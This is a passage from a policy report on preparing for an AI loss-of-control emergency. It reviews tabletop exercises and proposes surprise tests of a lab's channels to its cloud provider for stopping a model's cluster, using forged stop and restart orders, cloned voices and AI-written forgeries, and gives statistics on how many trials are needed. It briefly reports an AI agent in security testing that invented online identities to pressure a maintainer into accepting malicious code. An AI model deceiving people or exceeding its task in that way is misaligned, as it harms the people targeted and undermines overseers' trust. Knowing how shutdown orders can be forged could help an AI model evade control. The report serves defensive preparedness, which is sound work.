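The Institute for Security and Technology, which proposed CATALINK, ran two exercises in April and June 2025 about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI lab. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the first, held on April 8 alongside a conference in Washington. Participants played US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments including China's. They first received ambiguous intelligence about the lab, then signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese breakthrough in AI. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it.

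The institute has since drawn different conclusions from the two exercises. In February, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) wrote in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that the exercises revealed a gap in knowledge and perception about the consequences of losing control. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, the institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) cited them as evidence that monitoring and response lag well behind what current models can do. A discussion can reveal what policymakers don't know, but it is weak evidence about how well monitoring keeps up with real models. The events of July do make the August conclusion plausible.

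RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* covers three sessions in which German, Dutch and French officials debated at what point a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks becomes a national crisis. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP convenes tabletop exercise on AI threats to emergency response* describes a session in which public safety staff in Fairfax County, Virginia, considered how AI might delay emergency services, shut down their systems for long periods or undermine public trust in them. These threats are close to the problem of compromised channels, but the participants only discussed them.

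Some exercises may have tested compromised channels in private, because organizers do not always disclose their scenarios. In June 2024, CISA hosted the first US government and industry simulation of an attack involving AI. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), the agency did not disclose the scenario, which is normal for a tabletop exercise.

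### Dead lines in GridEx and Cyber Storm

Much larger exercises for power failures and ordinary cyberattacks have repeatedly exposed communication problems. GridEx, which NERC's information-sharing centre runs every two years, rehearses attacks on the North American power grid. For the 2015 exercise, NERC made a copy of the online portal that utilities use to share warnings. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Simulated attack on power grid highlights need for improved communications* (2016), distress calls and inquiries overwhelmed the copy, and critical information got lost. An adversary could cause the same failure by sending plausible questions faster than staff can read them.

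The 2021 scenario cut off landlines and mobile phones. Utility Dive reports that participants thought the loss of communications would "essentially halt" the work of restoring power, and wanted simple, highly reliable alternatives. The 2023 scenario disabled the facility that supports the regional coordinators' hotline. Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII’s security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk* reports that the resulting recommendations included ways to keep voice and data links working.

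The latest exercise, in November 2025, involved a sporting event, drones and military threats. According to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*, NERC's report of March 2, 2026 found that the regional coordinators and the council that represents the industry to government need better ways to stay in touch during a large emergency. A decade of exercises has produced rather similar advice. Progress may be slow, but the organisers change the scenario each time, so the repetition doesn't prove that the industry's links are no better than in 2015.

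CISA's equivalent for cyberattacks is Cyber Storm. In April 2024, more than 2,200 people responded over three days to a simulated attack on cloud systems, most of them from their normal workplaces. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) reports that some organisations found their main communication method didn't work and had no alternative on record. Others didn't know whom to call. Several, mostly large infrastructure companies and state governments, wanted an out-of-band tool, and participants mentioned Slack as an option. Slack would be out-of-band only for a company that normally uses something else and sets up separate logins and devices.

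The findings about cloud providers are more worrying for a lab. Most participants hadn't examined their provider contracts closely before the exercise, and some had no direct contact at a major provider because they bought its services through another company. The provider staff who took part received far fewer inquiries than expected. CISA notes that some organisations may not have needed help and that others hadn't discovered the attack by the end of the exercise. Still, a lab that has never practised with its provider could easily end up asking strangers, in an emergency, for something its contract doesn't cover.

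CISA scheduled Cyber Storm X for fall 2026, with about 2,000 participants, but does not appear to have published results yet. HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* notes that the exercise never touches live systems. This keeps it safe but limits what participants can learn. They may discover that their plan lists no backup channel, but they would not find out that a listed satellite phone has a dead battery.

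The published findings of GridEx and Cyber Storm also mainly concern lines that fail or become overloaded. They provide much less information about lines that work normally while an adversary listens or speaks on them.

### The labs' own rehearsals

In October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause would be a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months.

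The planning Curi describes is mostly political, covering public anger, blame and new laws, and focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. A company has good reason to prepare for those things, but an attack that cut off the internet would first make it hard for its executives to reach one another. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises but don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. It is unclear from these responses whether either company has practised working without its email and chat.

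### A test that people can fail

Organisations already use red-team tests to check their defences against intruders. Specialists attack an organisation's systems with its permission to see whether staff notice and stop them. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, describes two such tests by CISA. The testers got into both organisations. Staff at a water facility quickly detected and blocked them, while a government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. A discussion exercise might not have revealed this difference.

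FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) also argues that a completed assessment cannot show whether defences and procedures will work together. A lab and its cloud provider could find out through a surprise test run by a control team of two or three people from each company who take no part in the response.

The control team would start by forcing a switch to the backup channels. At a randomly chosen hour, it would suspend the response team's chat and email accounts, or tell the on-call engineer that an AI system may be reading them. The response team would then have to regroup using clean phones. Observers would record who took part, how long it took, and whether anyone kept discussing the incident in the old chat.

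Next, the control team would send forged messages. With the lead's consent, it could clone the lead's voice and call the provider with an order that has a wrong tag, a tag from an old order or no tag. It should mix these with genuine test orders so that the duty officer must tell them apart. AI agents could write some of the forgeries, since at least one has already tried something similar without being asked. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a case from the UK AI Security Institute's cyber testing in which an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. A human maintainer recognised the attempt and refused.

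The control team would also make some people unreachable. It could pick two decision makers at random and ask them to switch off their phones for three hours without telling anyone. This would test whether a successor takes over in time and whether the provider accepts the successor's authority.

Surprise tests can do real harm, as Hawaii's missile drill did. Forged and genuine test orders should therefore apply only to a spare cluster that no customer uses. Someone from the control team should sit beside the duty officer, ready to block any mistaken action on another machine. The team also needs a way to end the test at once if a real emergency begins. It should use a one-time key to authenticate the message ending the test, because an adversary would want responders to believe that a real emergency is only a drill.

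### What to measure

The targets in this table are suggestions for a lab that has practised for a year.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts reached within 15 minutes | People who answer and pass an identity check, divided by people called | 90% |
| Time to complete a verified stop order | From the start of the lead's call to an outside check that the cluster is unreachable | 20 minutes |
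| Forged orders accepted | Forged orders carried out, divided by forged orders sent | Under 5% for stops, under 1% for restarts |
| Genuine orders refused | Genuine orders refused or left undone for an hour, divided by genuine orders sent | Under 5% |
| Leaks | Messages about the incident on the old channels after the team has left them | None |

The lab should report how often duty officers refuse genuine orders alongside how often they accept forged ones, because an officer who refuses every order will never accept a forgery. Average response times can also be misleading when an action needs several people, since it has to wait for the slowest. If an action needs three people and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being reached within 15 minutes, the chance of reaching all three in that time is about 73 percent (0.9³).

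### How many trials are enough?

If a provider's staff refuse all 30 forged orders in a series of tests, their true rate of accepting forgeries could still be as high as about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the true chance of accepting a forgery is *p*, the chance of 30 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is still 5 percent when *p* is 9.5 percent. For larger numbers of trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper limit as the full calculation.

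| Forged orders sent, none accepted | Highest true rate at 95% confidence | Time needed at one a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 month |
| 10 | 26% | 10 months |
| 30 | 10% | 2½ years |
| 59 | 5% | 5 years |
| 299 | 1% | 25 years |

The open-source maintainer's refusal is a single trial, so it is compatible with almost any rate of accepting forgeries. Showing that the rate is no higher than 5 percent takes 59 trials if staff accept no forgeries, and 93 if they accept one.

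A forger has a one in a million chance of guessing a six-digit tag. That figure comes from arithmetic, so trials don't need to confirm it, and no lab could run enough of them to do so. The trials measure whether a tired officer actually recalculates the tag. If the officer skips that check one time in twenty and no other check catches the forgery, about 5 percent of forgeries are accepted, which is 50,000 times the calculated rate.

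The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble a real attack. Thirty calls to one officer in an afternoon mostly show how that officer behaves that afternoon. Officers will also become unusually suspicious if half the orders they receive are fake. If only one order in ten is forged, 30 forgeries require 300 orders, and a lab that sends one order a month would need 25 years to send that many. Six labs that share a provider and each send it one test order a week would send 312 orders a year, about 31 of them forged. Pooling the results makes sense as long as the labs follow the same procedure and their orders go to the same duty staff.

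A 10 percent acceptance rate is also much more serious for some orders than for others. If wrongly stopping a cluster does $300,000 of harm and wrongly restarting one lets a model do $30 million, then on average each forged stop order does $30,000 of harm and each forged restart order does $3 million. The control team should therefore mostly forge restart orders.
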